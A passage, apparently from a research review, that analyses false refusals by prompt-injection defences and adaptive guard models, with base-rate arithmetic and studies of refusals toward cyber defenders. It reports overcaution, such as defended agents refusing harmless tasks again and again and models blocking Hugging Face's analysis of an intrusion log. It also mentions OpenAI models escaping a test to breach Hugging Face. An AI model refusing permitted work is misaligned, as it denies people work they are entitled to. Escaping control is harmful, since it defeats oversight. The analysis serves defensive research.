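Injected instructions usually come after the legitimate ones, so a model can reduce its training error by treating later text as suspect. The Mistral results fit this explanation well, because both questions were in the same block of instructions. The Llama results are harder to interpret because the researchers put the second question in a separate part of the prompt labelled as input. StruQ and SecAlign are designed to stop models from obeying instructions in outside data, so a defended Llama that skips the question may partly be doing what its developers intended.

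Li and colleagues call all the missing answers refusals, but their count includes empty and garbled replies. They also say in one place that the undefended models answered questions in pairs, and in another that they answered them singly. A follow-up with five questions per prompt avoids this inconsistency. Undefended Mistral's response rate stayed steady across the five questions, while the StruQ version's dropped sharply from the second question onwards.

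The researchers also tested trigger words on these models by asking each one to judge whether a harmless sentence was an attack. Of the 113 sentences with three trigger words, undefended Llama wrongly flagged 8, the StruQ version 14 and the SecAlign version 18. With Mistral, StruQ raised the number from 3 to 17, but SecAlign reduced it to zero. Fine-tuning against attacks therefore doesn't always make a model more sensitive to these words.

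The evidence for topic bias is weaker. Li and colleagues argue that defended models perform poorly on subjects missing from their defence training, such as science and mathematics. Average accuracy on three academic benchmarks fell from 31.6% to 12.8% for Llama with StruQ and from 23.3% to 10.1% for Mistral with SecAlign. But the benchmarks measured wrong answers rather than false alarms, and the test did not compare familiar topics with unfamiliar ones. Three of the four defended averages almost exactly match those from the two-question test, so much of the apparent topic effect may be the position effect measured again.

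### False alarms in agents with several steps to complete

Li and Zhao (2026), in *The Autonomy Tax*, tested StruQ and SecAlign on 61 harmless samples of technical documentation containing words such as "ignore" and "override". Llama with StruQ refused 43 of them, about 70%, with almost no difference between general samples (21 of 30) and those about security (22 of 31). Llama with SecAlign refused only 1 of the 30 general samples but 14 of the 31 about security. For example, it accepted guidance on overriding a timeout setting but refused guidance on bypassing certificate checks in a development environment.

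StruQ behaves like an invoice rule that checks for one feature, in this case a trigger word. SecAlign behaves as though it also checks for security vocabulary. The extra condition prevents nearly all the false alarms on general documentation, but it does little for people who write about security, because their harmless documents have both features.

Li and Zhao looked for samples that an undefended model would handle and a defended one would refuse, so these percentages don't estimate how often the defences refuse harmless text in general. The contrast between StruQ and SecAlign is more informative than either total.

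The researchers also gave the models 97 harmless multi-step tasks, such as finding a report in a folder or transferring money between a user's own accounts. If an agent refused or produced an unusable command, the software around it prompted it to try again, up to 10 steps.

| Model | Usable first action | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, undefended | 96.9% | 86.6% |
| Llama 3 with StruQ | 22.7% | 80.4% |
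| Llama 3 with SecAlign | 52.6% | 63.9% |
| Llama 3.1 with Meta SecAlign | 94.8% | 85.6% |
| Mistral, undefended | 97.9% | 50.5% |
| Mistral with StruQ | 23.7% | 14.4% |
| Mistral with SecAlign | 53.6% | 1.0% |

A refusal that would deprive a chatbot user of one answer can make an agent fail the whole task. When asked to find a quarterly report, Llama with SecAlign replied that it could not access files, although its instructions listed the tools for doing so. It repeated this reply each time the software prompted it again, until it ran out of steps. Mistral with SecAlign checked a bank balance correctly, then refused nine times to make the transfer the user had requested.

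But not all of these failures are false alarms. At the first step, the agent has read only its instructions and the task, so no outside text could have triggered a false alarm. Most of StruQ's failures at that step were malformed commands, which look more like a lost skill than learned suspicion. SecAlign's were explicit refusals, which could reflect either excessive caution about tools or a reduced ability to use them.

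Llama with StruQ failed at the first step in 77% of tasks and still completed 80% of them, so retrying must often have worked. This doesn't fit Li and Zhao's argument that retries fail because the fault is systematic. Meta SecAlign, a version of the defence that Meta trained, did almost no damage to ordinary tasks. The harm therefore seems to depend on how developers train a defence.

### When surface features are good evidence

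Attackers do often write "ignore", just as fraudsters do send urgent invoices, so a guard that disregards such clues can miss real attacks. Li and Liu tried a standard technique for reducing a model's reliance on shortcuts. It cut their guard's false alarms on NotInject from 36% to 13%, but it also reduced the share of attacks the guard caught from 76% to 66%.

How well a word identifies attacks depends on how often harmless messages contain it. Suppose a service receives 10,000 messages, 100 of them attacks, and 96 of the attacks contain a particular word. The table shows what happens as that word becomes more common among the 9,900 harmless messages.

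| Harmless messages that contain the word | False alarms if the filter blocks the word | Chance that a blocked message is an attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | about 10 | 91% |
| 1% | 99 | 49% |
| 20% | 1,980 | 5% |

The top row might describe a bakery's order line and the bottom row a help desk for programmers. The filter catches the same 96 attacks in both places, so a test that uses only attacks would show no difference between them. Blocking could still be the right policy at the help desk if a miss did 100 times as much harm as a false alarm and the word were the only evidence. Usually there is more evidence, because the rest of the message often makes clear that the sender means no harm, and a filter that ignores it raises avoidable false alarms.

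Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, measured this problem with prompts that were not written to fool a detector. They chose 872 harmless prompts that touched on subjects such as security or prompt design from public sets of conversations and instructions. Their most accurate detector scored 0.99 out of 1 in its standard test on F1, a measure that combines the share of attacks caught with the share of flags that are correct. It wrongly flagged about 1% of the harmless prompts in that test, but 31% of the 872 prompts.

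Moving the detector's threshold did not solve the problem, because the detector could not distinguish harmless prompts from attacks well enough. On a larger set that added 600 harmless prompts written to resemble attacks, one version of the detector gave 32% of the prompts at least a 90% probability of being an attack. Shire and Kim then tried every threshold that kept the F1 score at 0.95 or above, and the lowest false refusal rate they could reach on the 872 collected prompts averaged 23% across five training runs.

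Shire and Kim treat reliance on surface features as a hypothesis, because they did not examine which parts of a prompt produced the high scores. Attacks and harmless prompts do share some wording. A simple list of suspicious patterns, with no training, caught only 3.5% of attacks in the standard test but flagged 23% of the larger harmless set. These rates are for prompts about security and related subjects, so the number of false alarms in a real service would depend on how often its users write about those subjects.

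## What changes between the hostile setting and ordinary use

An accounts agent might learn to detect fraud from a set of invoices, half of them fraudulent, and then be used at a company where almost all invoices are genuine. This is a distribution shift, a difference between the situations an agent learned from and those it meets later. It can make most of the agent's alarms false, even if the agent learned its original lesson perfectly. The right correction depends on whether the change is in how common fraud is, what the invoices look like, or what a feature of an invoice means.

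### Three kinds of distribution shift

Base-rate shift is a change in how often attacks occur. For example, the share of invoices that are fraudulent might fall from one in two to one in a thousand, while fraudsters and honest suppliers each send the same kinds of invoice as before.

In covariate shift, the mix of cases changes, but the risk of each kind of case stays the same. Suppose the company opens an office in Lisbon, and small local firms start sending invoices in Portuguese. These are no riskier than similar invoices in English, but the agent has seen very few of them, so it may mistake an unfamiliar layout for a warning sign.

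Concept shift is a change in what a feature indicates. For example, two banks merge, and hundreds of honest suppliers send new account numbers in the same month. Changed bank details used to be strong evidence of fraud, but now they usually mean that a supplier has followed its bank's instructions. An honest supplier's invoice may look exactly like one the agent was right to block a year earlier.

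The table states the differences in symbols, where *x* stands for the features of a case and *y* for whether it is hostile.

| Shift | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Base-rate | $P(y)$, how common attacks are | $P(x \mid y)$, what hostile and harmless cases each look like |
| Covariate | $P(x)$, which cases arrive | $P(y \mid x)$, the risk of a case with given features |
| Concept | $P(y \mid x)$, the risk of a case with given features | Possibly $P(x)$, so that nothing looks different |

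A base-rate shift also changes the risk of each invoice, but it multiplies every invoice's odds of fraud by the same factor. Concept shift is much harder to correct because it raises or lowers the odds for only some invoices.

### When attacks become rare

Suppose a detector catches 95% of fraudulent invoices and wrongly flags 2% of genuine ones. The table shows what it would do with 100,000 invoices.

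| Fraudulent invoices | Frauds caught | Genuine invoices flagged | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 47,500 | 1,000 | 98% |
| 1 in 100 | 950 | 1,980 | 32% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 95 | 1,998 | 4.5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 10 | about 2,000 | 0.5% |

The detector works equally well in every row, with a false refusal rate of 2%. Only the mix of invoices changes. If engineers see the false refusal rate itself rise, something other than the base rate has changed. For example, Shire and Kim's detector flagged a far larger share of harmless prompts in one collection than in another, and rarer attacks cannot explain that difference.

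When one invoice in a thousand is fraudulent, a flagged invoice has a 4.5% risk of fraud. An agent that still treats every alarm as 98% certain overestimates that risk about twentyfold. With a blocking threshold just under 1%, the agent should still block the invoice. At one fraud in 10,000, the risk falls to about 0.5%, and the agent should pay a flagged invoice unless there is other evidence of fraud.

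*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) introduced the argument to intrusion detection, the automatic search for break-ins to computer systems. The journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), uses a hypothetical office as an example. It has a few dozen users, whose computers write a million log records a day. Two intrusions a day leave traces in ten records each, for a total of 20 records in the million.

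If a detector caught every one of those intrusion records and flagged about 1 harmless record in 100,000, two-thirds of its alarms would be correct. If it flagged 1 harmless record in 1,000, only about 2% of its alarms would be correct. The detection rate matters much less. At the lower false alarm rate, reducing detection from 100% to 70% lowers the share of correct alarms only from 66% to 58%. Axelsson concludes that false alarms are the limiting factor for such a system.

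"The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection" cites studies of power stations and paper mills which suggest that most human operators lose faith in a device long before half its alarms are false, though nobody had run such experiments on intrusion detection at the time. An agent that blocks payments automatically will keep acting on its detector's alarms however many are false, and the suppliers whose payments it blocks have no way to ignore them.

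### Correcting for a new base rate

When only the base rate has changed, an engineer can correct the agent's estimates without retraining it. Bayes' theorem, which Axelsson also uses, gives the odds that a case is hostile as a product of two parts:

$$\frac{P(\text{hostile} \mid x)}{P(\text{harmless} \mid x)} = \frac{P(x \mid \text{hostile})}{P(x \mid \text{harmless})} \times \frac{q}{1-q}$$

The base rate *q* is the share of all cases that are hostile. The fraction before it measures how much more typical the features are of hostile cases than of harmless ones, and a base-rate shift leaves that fraction alone. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the correction removes the old base rate and adds the new one:

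$$\ell_{\text{new}}(x) = \ell_{\text{old}}(x) - \log\frac{q_{\text{old}}}{1-q_{\text{old}}} + \log\frac{q_{\text{new}}}{1-q_{\text{new}}}$$

Here ℓ is the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds that the case is hostile. An agent that learned from equal numbers of frauds and genuine invoices has an old term of zero. If one invoice in a thousand is now fraudulent, the new term is about −6.91. An invoice that the agent scored at about 98% has log-odds of about 3.86. The correction lowers this to −3.05, a probability of about 4.5%, as in the table.

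The correction lowers a score of 99.9% to 50%, and a score of 60% to about 0.15%. With a threshold just under 1%, the corrected agent should block only the invoices it originally scored above about 91%. It would now pay a caterer it had scored at 60%, whom it would have blocked before.

The method requires accurate scores for the original mix of cases and a good estimate of the new base rate. If the company assumes one fraud in a thousand and the true rate is one in a hundred, the corrected odds will be about ten times too low, so the agent will miss frauds.

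Covariate shift can make the correction badly wrong. Suppose the detector flags 30% of genuine invoices from Lisbon instead of 2%. If one invoice in a thousand is fraudulent, only about 0.3% of its alarms on Lisbon invoices are correct, but the correction still predicts 4.5%. The scores themselves are wrong, and the remedy is to show the agent harmless Portuguese invoices.

The correction also cannot handle concept shift, because it subtracts the same amount from every invoice's score. After the bank merger, the agent needs to give less weight to changed bank details at one bank while staying suspicious of them elsewhere. Subtracting enough to clear all the affected suppliers would also clear many real frauds.

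### Requests from a student cyber-defence competition

People who defend computer networks send a language model few hostile requests, a lower base rate than among the general public. Their harmless requests also contain many more of the words that attackers use, as do harmless requests at the help desk for programmers.

*Defensive Refusal Bias*, by Campbell, Kale and colleagues at the AI company Scale AI (2026), examined how language models handle requests from cybersecurity defenders. The researchers collected 2,390 requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where student teams protect live systems against professional attackers. Because all the requests came from defenders in a sanctioned contest, the researchers treat every refusal as a false alarm.

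The study tested three models from 2024, all of which had learned what to refuse before release. The models learned nothing from the students' requests, so the study measures how far their existing caution extends to a new setting. Overall, the models refused 12.2% of requests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o refused 10.2% and Llama 3.3 refused 6.6%. Newer models may behave quite differently.

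The refusal rate depended heavily on the task. The models refused 43.8% of requests about system hardening (making a computer's settings more secure), 34.3% of those about malware analysis, 18.9% of those about incident response, and none of those about log analysis.

These rates are probably too high. Campbell and colleagues counted refusals with a program that searched each answer for set phrases, including "potentially malicious" and "could be used for", which a helpful answer about malware might also contain. They checked 200 answers by hand and found refusals in 35%, while the program found them in 50%. They treat their figures as upper bounds and argue that the patterns still hold. But if those phrases appear more often in answers about malware than in answers about firewalls, the program also exaggerates the differences between tasks. The count also includes vague answers and polite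 deflections, although Campbell (2026), in *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, describes the same 12.2% as outright refusals.

The zero for log analysis also needs careful interpretation. The researchers sorted requests by keyword and gave each one the first label that fitted, with log analysis last on the list. The category therefore contains only log requests with none of the keywords for the other seven tasks. A request to search logs for traces of malware, for example, would count as malware analysis.

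### How much the vocabulary explains

Requests containing at least one of 11 attack-related words, such as "exploit" or "payload", were refused 30.5% of the time, 2.72 times the 11.2% rate for other requests. The two groups consist of different requests from different moments in the competition, although the paper describes them as equivalent in meaning. The harder or more aggressive tasks may simply use those words more often.

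The reported rates also imply that only about 120 of the 2,390 requests contained any of the listed words, and those requests account for roughly 37 of the 291 refusals. Nearly nine in ten refusals therefore involved requests with none of the listed words, so the vocabulary can't be the main cause.

In a further test, the researchers trained classifiers to predict which requests the models would refuse, and scored each classifier by how often it rated a refused request as more likely to be refused than an answered one. Guessing would score 0.5. A classifier given only the attack words and claims of authorisation scored 0.57, while one given a numerical summary of the whole request's meaning scored 0.83. The models seem to have become cautious about a broad subject area, unlike the guard models that reacted to single trigger words in controlled tests. If so, removing suspicious words from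 a request would help only a little, because its subject would still resemble that of an attack.

### Whether stating authorisation helped

Telling the model that the user had permission did not reduce refusals. The model refused 21.8% of requests with phrases such as "blue team" (the defending side) and 11.6% of the rest. It refused 50.0% of requests that also contained attack vocabulary, compared with 28.7% of those with attack vocabulary alone. The 50.0% figure is the least reliable in the study, since the other rates imply that it describes only about ten requests.

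Campbell and colleagues also rewrote requests to leave out the authorisation, and the rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. This is better evidence because the task stays the same. But the one rewrite they print also changes the stated purpose, from training "cyber athletes" to improving the users' own skills. They don't report resending the original requests, so some of the fall could come from models answering differently from one attempt to the next.

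They suggest that attackers often claim to be security researchers when they try to talk a model out of its safety rules, and that models learn to distrust the claim. This distrust could be justified in the setting where the model learned it. If 10% of attackers and 5% of honest users made the claim, hearing it would double the odds that the user was an attacker. In a competition with no attackers among the users, the same inference produces only false alarms.

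The result could matter more for agents than for people. A student can rephrase a refused request, but an agent that investigates break-ins may have a standing instruction saying it is authorised, and may be unable to continue after a refusal. Campbell and colleagues raise this concern but do not test it, because their data consists of single requests written by people.

### Refusals after the Hugging Face intrusion

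Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) gives a first-hand account of refusals during a real emergency. In July 2026 the company, which hosts AI models and datasets, detected an intrusion by an automated attacker that left more than 17,000 recorded events. The attacker turned out to be a group of OpenAI models that had escaped from a test.

Hugging Face tried to analyse the log with commercial models, but the log contained real attack commands and exploit code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. According to Fortune (2026), the models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, and Hugging Face later reported that they "refused a large part of that work". The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (anybody can download and run it), on its own computers. In the student competition, no log analysis requests were refused, but a student's request containing this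 kind of material would have been put in another category.

Bianco (2026) discussed the case in August in *The safety penalty*, an opinion article for Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group. He argues that safeguards meant for the general public slow down defenders while attackers choose models that don't refuse. He writes that switching to GLM-5.2 delayed Hugging Face's response. Hugging Face mentions no delay in its disclosure, and says that AI analysis let it finish in hours what would usually take days. Both accounts could be true, but neither company says how much time Hugging Face lost to the refusals.

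Bianco's argument supports requiring stronger evidence before a model refuses a request, because a refusal prevents less harm if an attacker can easily use another model. The argument is weaker when hosted models are far ahead of the alternatives, and Bianco accepts that their lead made the friction worthwhile until a few months before his first article. In *Sorry, I can’t help with that* (2026), published two days after that article, he says he isn't opposed to safeguards but wants each organisation to set its own. Hugging Face also says its experience is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

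Cisco Talos also published a test in which it asked models to inspect a collection of security logs and judge whether they were real or computer-generated. Safeguards blocked 21 of 31 attempts by Claude Fable, and 10 of the 20 planned reviews never produced a result. The share of blocked attempts is higher than the share of failed reviews because the testers retried some blocked reviews.

Talos may have measured Fable's ordinary safeguards, although it stresses that its account belonged to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which relaxes safeguards for approved security professionals. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* page lists only Opus and Sonnet models as covered before October 2026.

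### How developers responded

When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it said that it had tuned the model's safeguards conservatively, that they would sometimes catch harmless requests, and that they triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. The Talos result is compatible with that low average. If security work made up 1% of sessions and the safeguards interrupted two-thirds of those sessions, that would add less than one percentage point to the overall rate. A developer who watches only the average could easily overlook a group of users whose work is blocked most of the time.

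Some of the later changes came before Bianco's articles, so they can't be replies to them. In July, PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* reported that OpenAI had brought Hugging Face into its trusted access programme. That month, Anthropic released Opus 5 with less restrictive safeguards than Fable 5, and SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic expected about 85% fewer interventions. Fewer interventions don't necessarily mean better judgement, because a looser filter also tends to miss more attacks.

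On 6 October 2026, Anthropic replaced the single access level in its verification programme with three tiers. The lowest, Defense Access, covers incident response and malware analysis. Applicants verify their identity, describe their security work and confirm that they protect their accounts. Anthropic doesn't present the change as a reply to Hugging Face or Talos.

Anyone can write "I'm on the blue team", but an attacker would find it harder to pass an identity check, so hostile requests should be rarer among approved users. Lowering the safeguards for that group is a way of adjusting for this lower base rate. It doesn't teach the system to recognise a harmless malware question, and Anthropic warns that approved users may still get refusals for permitted work. The company aims to decide on Defense Access applications within two days, so a security team would need to apply before an attack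 begins.

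## Guards that learn from attacks after release

The models in the student competition had learned their caution before release. Some newer systems keep learning from attacks they encounter after release, so researchers can compare how one system treats harmless requests before and after it learns from an attack. Most of these systems are guard models, but two change the rules a language agent works under. The attacks are mainly jailbreaks, requests written to get a model to do something its safeguards should prevent.

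### Adapting to a handful of attacks

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, assumed that no guard could stop every jailbreak and measured how well a guard could adapt after a few had succeeded. Their guard, Llama Guard 2, screened requests to three language models. They had a language model write about 1,000 variants of each of six kinds of attack, starting from as few as one successful example of each. They then fine-tuned the guard on the attacks and an equal number of harmless requests.

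Fine-tuning the guard on one example of each kind of attack cut the success rate of further attacks by an average of 99.6%, and by 93.6% for variants of a kind the guard had never seen. Another method, which used fewer resources, wrote text patterns to match the known attacks. It also worked well on attacks of the same kind but did much worse on the unseen variants.

Peng and colleagues tested for false alarms using WildChat, a public collection of people's requests to ChatGPT. The false refusal rate rose under all five methods they tried. They show the rates in a chart without giving the numbers, call the increases acceptable, and report that fine-tuning the guard caused the smallest increase.

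That small increase is weak evidence that the guard's caution stayed narrow. After fine-tuning, the researchers reset its threshold so that it refused the same share of the training data as before. That share could stay the same even if the guard stopped refusing 20 harmless questions about medicine and started refusing 20 harmless ones that resemble the new attacks. The guard had also trained on WildChat requests, which the researchers acknowledge probably helped it in the test. The collection had already been filtered for inappropriate content, so few of its requests would have looked much like an attack.

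### What a near miss rules out

Ordinary harmless requests do little to correct a lesson that is too broad. In the accounts agent's case, 16 rules fit what it has seen after one fraud. If it then learns that an invoice with none of the fraud's four features was genuine, it can eliminate only the empty rule, which blocks every invoice, so 15 rules remain.

Suppose instead that the genuine invoice was an urgent PDF from a new supplier, with unchanged bank details. The eight rules that don't mention bank details would all have blocked it, so the agent can discard them. The other eight of the 16 rules block an invoice only if its bank details have changed, so the agent will now pay the caterer.

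A harmless invoice that shares *k* features with the fraud removes 2^*k* of the original rules, so each extra shared feature doubles the number. With 20 features, a harmless invoice that shares 19 of them removes about half a million rules, while an invoice that shares none removes only one.

A wrongly labelled near miss can do just as much damage. If a second fraud has changed bank details but isn't urgent, and a clerk records it as genuine, the guard again discards eight rules. This time the remaining eight all require the word "urgent", so any fraudster who leaves it out will get paid.

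### A memory of paired conditions

*MEMBRANE* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard that learns from near misses. Its weights stay fixed, but it keeps a memory of up to 200 entries, each with one set of conditions for blocking a request and another for allowing a similar harmless one. For the accounts agent, an entry might block invoices with new bank details that nobody has confirmed, and allow urgent invoices from new suppliers if the bank details are unchanged.

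Each entry also records the attack's method, the requested action and the intended harm. The system files entries by method rather than subject, so one entry can cover attacks about unrelated subjects.

When a request arrives, the system retrieves up to 15 similar entries. A language model, which Choi and colleagues call the Retrieval Critic, then marks each entry as applicable, possibly applicable or irrelevant. The system normally drops the irrelevant ones, which may share only a name or a date with the request. The guard reads the request alongside the remaining entries and allows or refuses it. If the critic finds nothing that applies, the guard still receives a few of the closest entries, so it can sometimes receive an unrelated lesson.

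The system learns by taking a harmful request and a harmless counterpart and checking whether the guard handled each correctly. A language model then decides whether to create, revise or delete a memory entry, or leave the memory unchanged. For example, if the guard refused the harmless request, a revision can broaden the conditions for allowing a request. Ordinary code rejects any new entry that is malformed or nearly duplicates an existing one.

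The researchers tested the guard on AgentHarm, a benchmark for agents that use tools. It pairs each harmful task with a harmless counterpart. They let the guard learn from 32 pairs, froze its memory, then tested it on 176 other pairs under six kinds of attack. The guard refused 7% to 14% of the harmless tasks. Two other guards with adaptive memories, AGrail and GuardAgent, refused 28% to 53%.

The table gives averages over the six attacks and the original tasks without any attack.

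| Guard | Harmful tasks refused | Harmless tasks refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7% | 0% |
| Membrane | 72.4% | 9.4% |
| AGrail | 60.2% | 30.0% |
| GuardAgent | 80.9% | 52.5% |

Membrane did better than AGrail on both measures. GuardAgent stopped more harmful tasks than Membrane, so the choice between those two depends on how much harm a miss does compared with a false alarm, and on what share of tasks are hostile. If a miss does 100 times as much harm, GuardAgent is better when more than about 5% of tasks are hostile. Most services probably see far fewer attacks than that, which favours Membrane.

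Membrane's low false refusal rate also depends on the language model behind it. The main tests used Qwen3-8B, a small open model. When Choi and colleagues repeated the AgentHarm test with four other open models, false refusals ranged from 11% to 48%. With Qwen3-32B, a larger model from the same family, the rate was at least 35% under every attack. The researchers did not run the rival guards with these models, so we can't tell whether Membrane would have kept its advantage.

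### False refusals on a live stream

Choi and colleagues also let the guard keep learning during the test. This is the closest published research has come to following one system from an attack to the false alarms it later raises.

The researchers built a small memory from five of the six kinds of attack, then sent the guard a stream of requests that mixed attacks of the sixth kind with harmless counterparts. The guard had to decide on each request before learning from it. They compared it with a copy whose memory was frozen. They repeated the test with each kind of attack left out of the initial memory in turn, once with chat requests from a benchmark called HarmBench and once with AgentHarm tasks, which made 12 streams.

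By the end, the learning guard refused more harmless requests than the frozen copy on 11 of the 12 streams. The averages below are calculated from the results for each stream.

| Streams | Attacks missed, frozen | Attacks missed, learning | False refusals, frozen | False refusals, learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat requests, average of six | 23% | 13% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Agent tasks, average of six | 44% | 20% | 6.4% | 13.8% |
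| Agent tasks, stream with the largest rise | 73.9% | 34.5% | 5.1% | 17.0% |

The effect was less uniform than the count of 11 makes it look. The increases were between 0.1 and 2.9 percentage points on the chat streams, where some could easily be chance, and between 4.9 and 11.9 points on the agent streams.

Choi and colleagues argue that the guard was too permissive at first because its starting memory came from few examples, and that learning brought it closer to the balance of a guard prepared with all 32 pairs. The final false refusal rates on agent tasks support this, ranging from 9% to 18%, not far above the fully prepared guard's 7% to 14%. But each agent stream ended after 176 attacks, so the results don't show whether false refusals would level off or keep rising.

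Half of the requests in these streams were hostile. Suppose instead that a service receives 100,000 requests, 100 of them attacks like those in the stream with the largest rise. A guard that learns would catch about 39 more attacks than one with a frozen memory, but it would also refuse about 11,900 more harmless requests. Even if a missed attack did 100 times as much harm as a false alarm, the frozen memory would do less harm overall. At that ratio, learning becomes the better choice once attacks exceed about 0.3% of requests.

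### What the pairs contribute

The researchers added Membrane's parts one at a time to find out which ones limit false refusals. The table shows the results on agent tasks. These tests used a later version of the software with two optional features switched off, so the rates can be compared with each other but not with the earlier ones.

| What the guard has | Attacks missed | Harmless tasks refused |
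|---|---|---|
| No memory | 36.2% | 14.3% |
| Past requests, stored with the guard's verdicts | 30.3% | 12.7% |
| Written entries about attacks only | 18.7% | 27.3% |
| The same, with space for conditions to allow | 20.8% | 29.3% |
| The same, learning from harmless counterparts | 22.3% | 13.2% |
| The same, with the Retrieval Critic | 21.7% | 14.0% |

Written lessons about attacks helped the guard catch many more of them, but nearly doubled its false refusals. Adding a place to describe harmless exceptions did not help while the system had no harmless examples to put there. Once it learned from actual harmless counterparts to the attacks, false refusals fell by more than half, while missed attacks rose by 1.5 points. This agrees with the invoice example, where harmless cases eliminate the broad rules.

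False refusals increased only when the system turned individual attacks into general written conditions. Storing the raw requests instead caused no increase but stopped fewer attacks.

The Retrieval Critic seems to affect false alarms less than its role would suggest. It made almost no difference in this comparison. In the earlier version, removing it raised false refusals on agent tasks from 6.3% to 8.8% but lowered them on chat requests from 3.5% to 2.6%. It helped more consistently with catching attacks.

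### Harmless requests that look harmful

Many of the harmless counterparts in these tests did not closely resemble attacks. AgentHarm came with its own, but HarmBench had none, so Choi and colleagues had a language model write them. Three of the researchers rated 100 of the generated requests for how harmful they looked on a scale from 1 to 5, and the average was 1.23. A guard can allow such requests without having learned to make fine distinctions.

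One of the AgentHarm examples is similarly easy. The harmful task is to write a hateful email to a particular person, and its harmless counterpart is to send an encouraging one. The two emails differ in purpose, but the pair gives little evidence of how a guard would treat a harmless email that quotes abuse to report it.

The researchers ran a harder test with XSTest and OR-Bench-Hard, two collections by other teams that contain harmless requests written to resemble harmful ones. XSTest also includes plainly harmful requests. The researchers compared Membrane with guards they had fine-tuned on attacks and harmless counterparts from the same warm-up data. The fine-tuned guards in the table had been trained on five of the six kinds of attack.

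| Guard | Harmless XSTest requests refused | Harmless OR-Bench-Hard requests refused | Harmful XSTest requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no memory | 16.0% | 56.9% | 89.5% |
| Qwen3-8B with Membrane's memory | 9.1% | 33.5% | 89.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | 52.5% | 94.1% | 99.3% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 2.8% | 18.7% | 82.0% |
| Llama Guard 3, fine-tuned | 23.0% | 85.1% | 97.6% |

Membrane's memory reduced false refusals by about 40% on both collections without letting more harmful requests through, so the benefit isn't limited to harmless requests that are easy to tell from harmful ones. Membrane still refused a third of the harmless requests in the harder collection. Llama Guard 3 refused fewer of these but also blocked fewer harmful requests.

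Fine-tuning had the opposite effect from the memory, although both learned from attacks paired with harmless counterparts. Choi and colleagues suggest that a small amount of attack-like training data shifts a guard's judgements on all requests, while a memory entry affects only the requests that retrieve it. A guard can therefore learn from such pairs and still overgeneralise badly, particularly if the harmless examples look nothing like attacks.

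These results seem to contradict Peng and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning raised false refusals the least. But they tested the guard on ordinary requests and had reset its threshold after fine-tuning. Either difference could explain the disagreement.

### Sangfor's production guard

Fine-tuning can also reduce false alarms if developers choose the harmless examples carefully. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that has updated the commercial guard of Sangfor Technologies, a Chinese security company, since April 2026. It labels each conversation harmful or harmless and can learn about a new threat in 16 to 24 hours.

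A round of learning starts when Sangfor's security staff confirm a threat that the guard has mishandled and supply a description and at least 30 examples. Software also looks for groups of unusual conversations in the guard's traffic, but people decide whether a group is a new danger, a harmless change in what customers ask about, or noise. Their judgement matters for false alarms because unfamiliar traffic is often safe.

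Three language models then write about 4,000 training examples, half harmful and half harmless. If the threat is a new subject, such as help with gambling, every harmless example closely resembles a harmful one on that subject but might, for instance, discourage gambling. If attackers have found a new style for harmful requests, the system puts ordinary harmless requests into that style too, and between 20% and 30% of the harmless examples must also closely resemble harmful ones in content. Both methods keep the guard from treating a subject or a style as proof of harm.

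Next, the system chooses which examples to keep. It runs the current guard eight times on each one, and counts the example as hard if the guard is ever wrong or its average confidence is 0.8 or lower. It keeps every hard example. It also adds easy examples, half as many as the hard ones for the label the guard handles better and a quarter as many for the label it handles worse.

The gambling round shows why the two proportions differ. The original guard mostly missed harmful requests about gambling, so most of the hard examples were harmful: 1,520 were labelled harmful and 560 harmless, calculated from the totals that Ming and colleagues report. A guard trained on those alone would see nearly three times as many harmful examples as harmless ones, and might learn to flag gambling in general. The system therefore added 280 easy harmless examples and 380 easy harmful ones, which reduced the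 imbalance to just over two to one in the final set of 2,740.

The original guard had the opposite problem with requests presented as role-play. It caught 97.4% of the harmful requests but also flagged 66.9% of the harmless ones, as if role-play itself were a sign of danger. The table compares ways of choosing the training examples for both threats.

| Training examples for the new threat | Gambling: harmful caught | Gambling: false alarms | Role-play: harmful caught | Role-play: false alarms |
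|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original guard) | 42.6% | 17.8% | 97.4% | 66.9% |
| All 4,000 | 96.9% | 2.0% | 97.6% | 1.4% |
| Hard examples only | 89.9% | 8.8% | 89.4% | 3.1% |
| Sangfor's proportions | 98.9% | 1.5% | 97.7% | 1.7% |
| Sangfor's proportions, reversed | 96.6% | 8.0% | 95.3% | 1.4% |

The false alarm rate on role-play fell from two-thirds to under 2%, while the guard caught slightly more attacks. A higher threshold alone would have let more attacks through, so the guard must have become better at distinguishing harmful role-play from harmless role-play.

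The careful proportions contributed less. Training on all 4,000 examples gave similar false alarm rates, so the main advantage of selecting examples was a smaller training set. Selecting only the hard examples was clearly worse. Reversing the proportions added harmless role-play examples and slightly lowered false alarms on role-play. It also cut the harmless gambling examples from 840 to 700, and false alarms on gambling rose from 1.5% to 8.0%. That rise is surprisingly large for a change of that size, and chance may have contributed, because Ming and colleagues give one result per setting.

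The test conversations came mostly from Sangfor's own traffic, which makes them more realistic than invented pairs. But the false alarm rates cover only conversations related to the new threat. For other subjects, the paper reports F1 scores on six public benchmarks. These scores changed little over six rounds, and the XSTest score rose from 79.7 to 82.7. However, false alarms could rise without changing the F1 score if misses also fell.

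### Lessons drawn from failures

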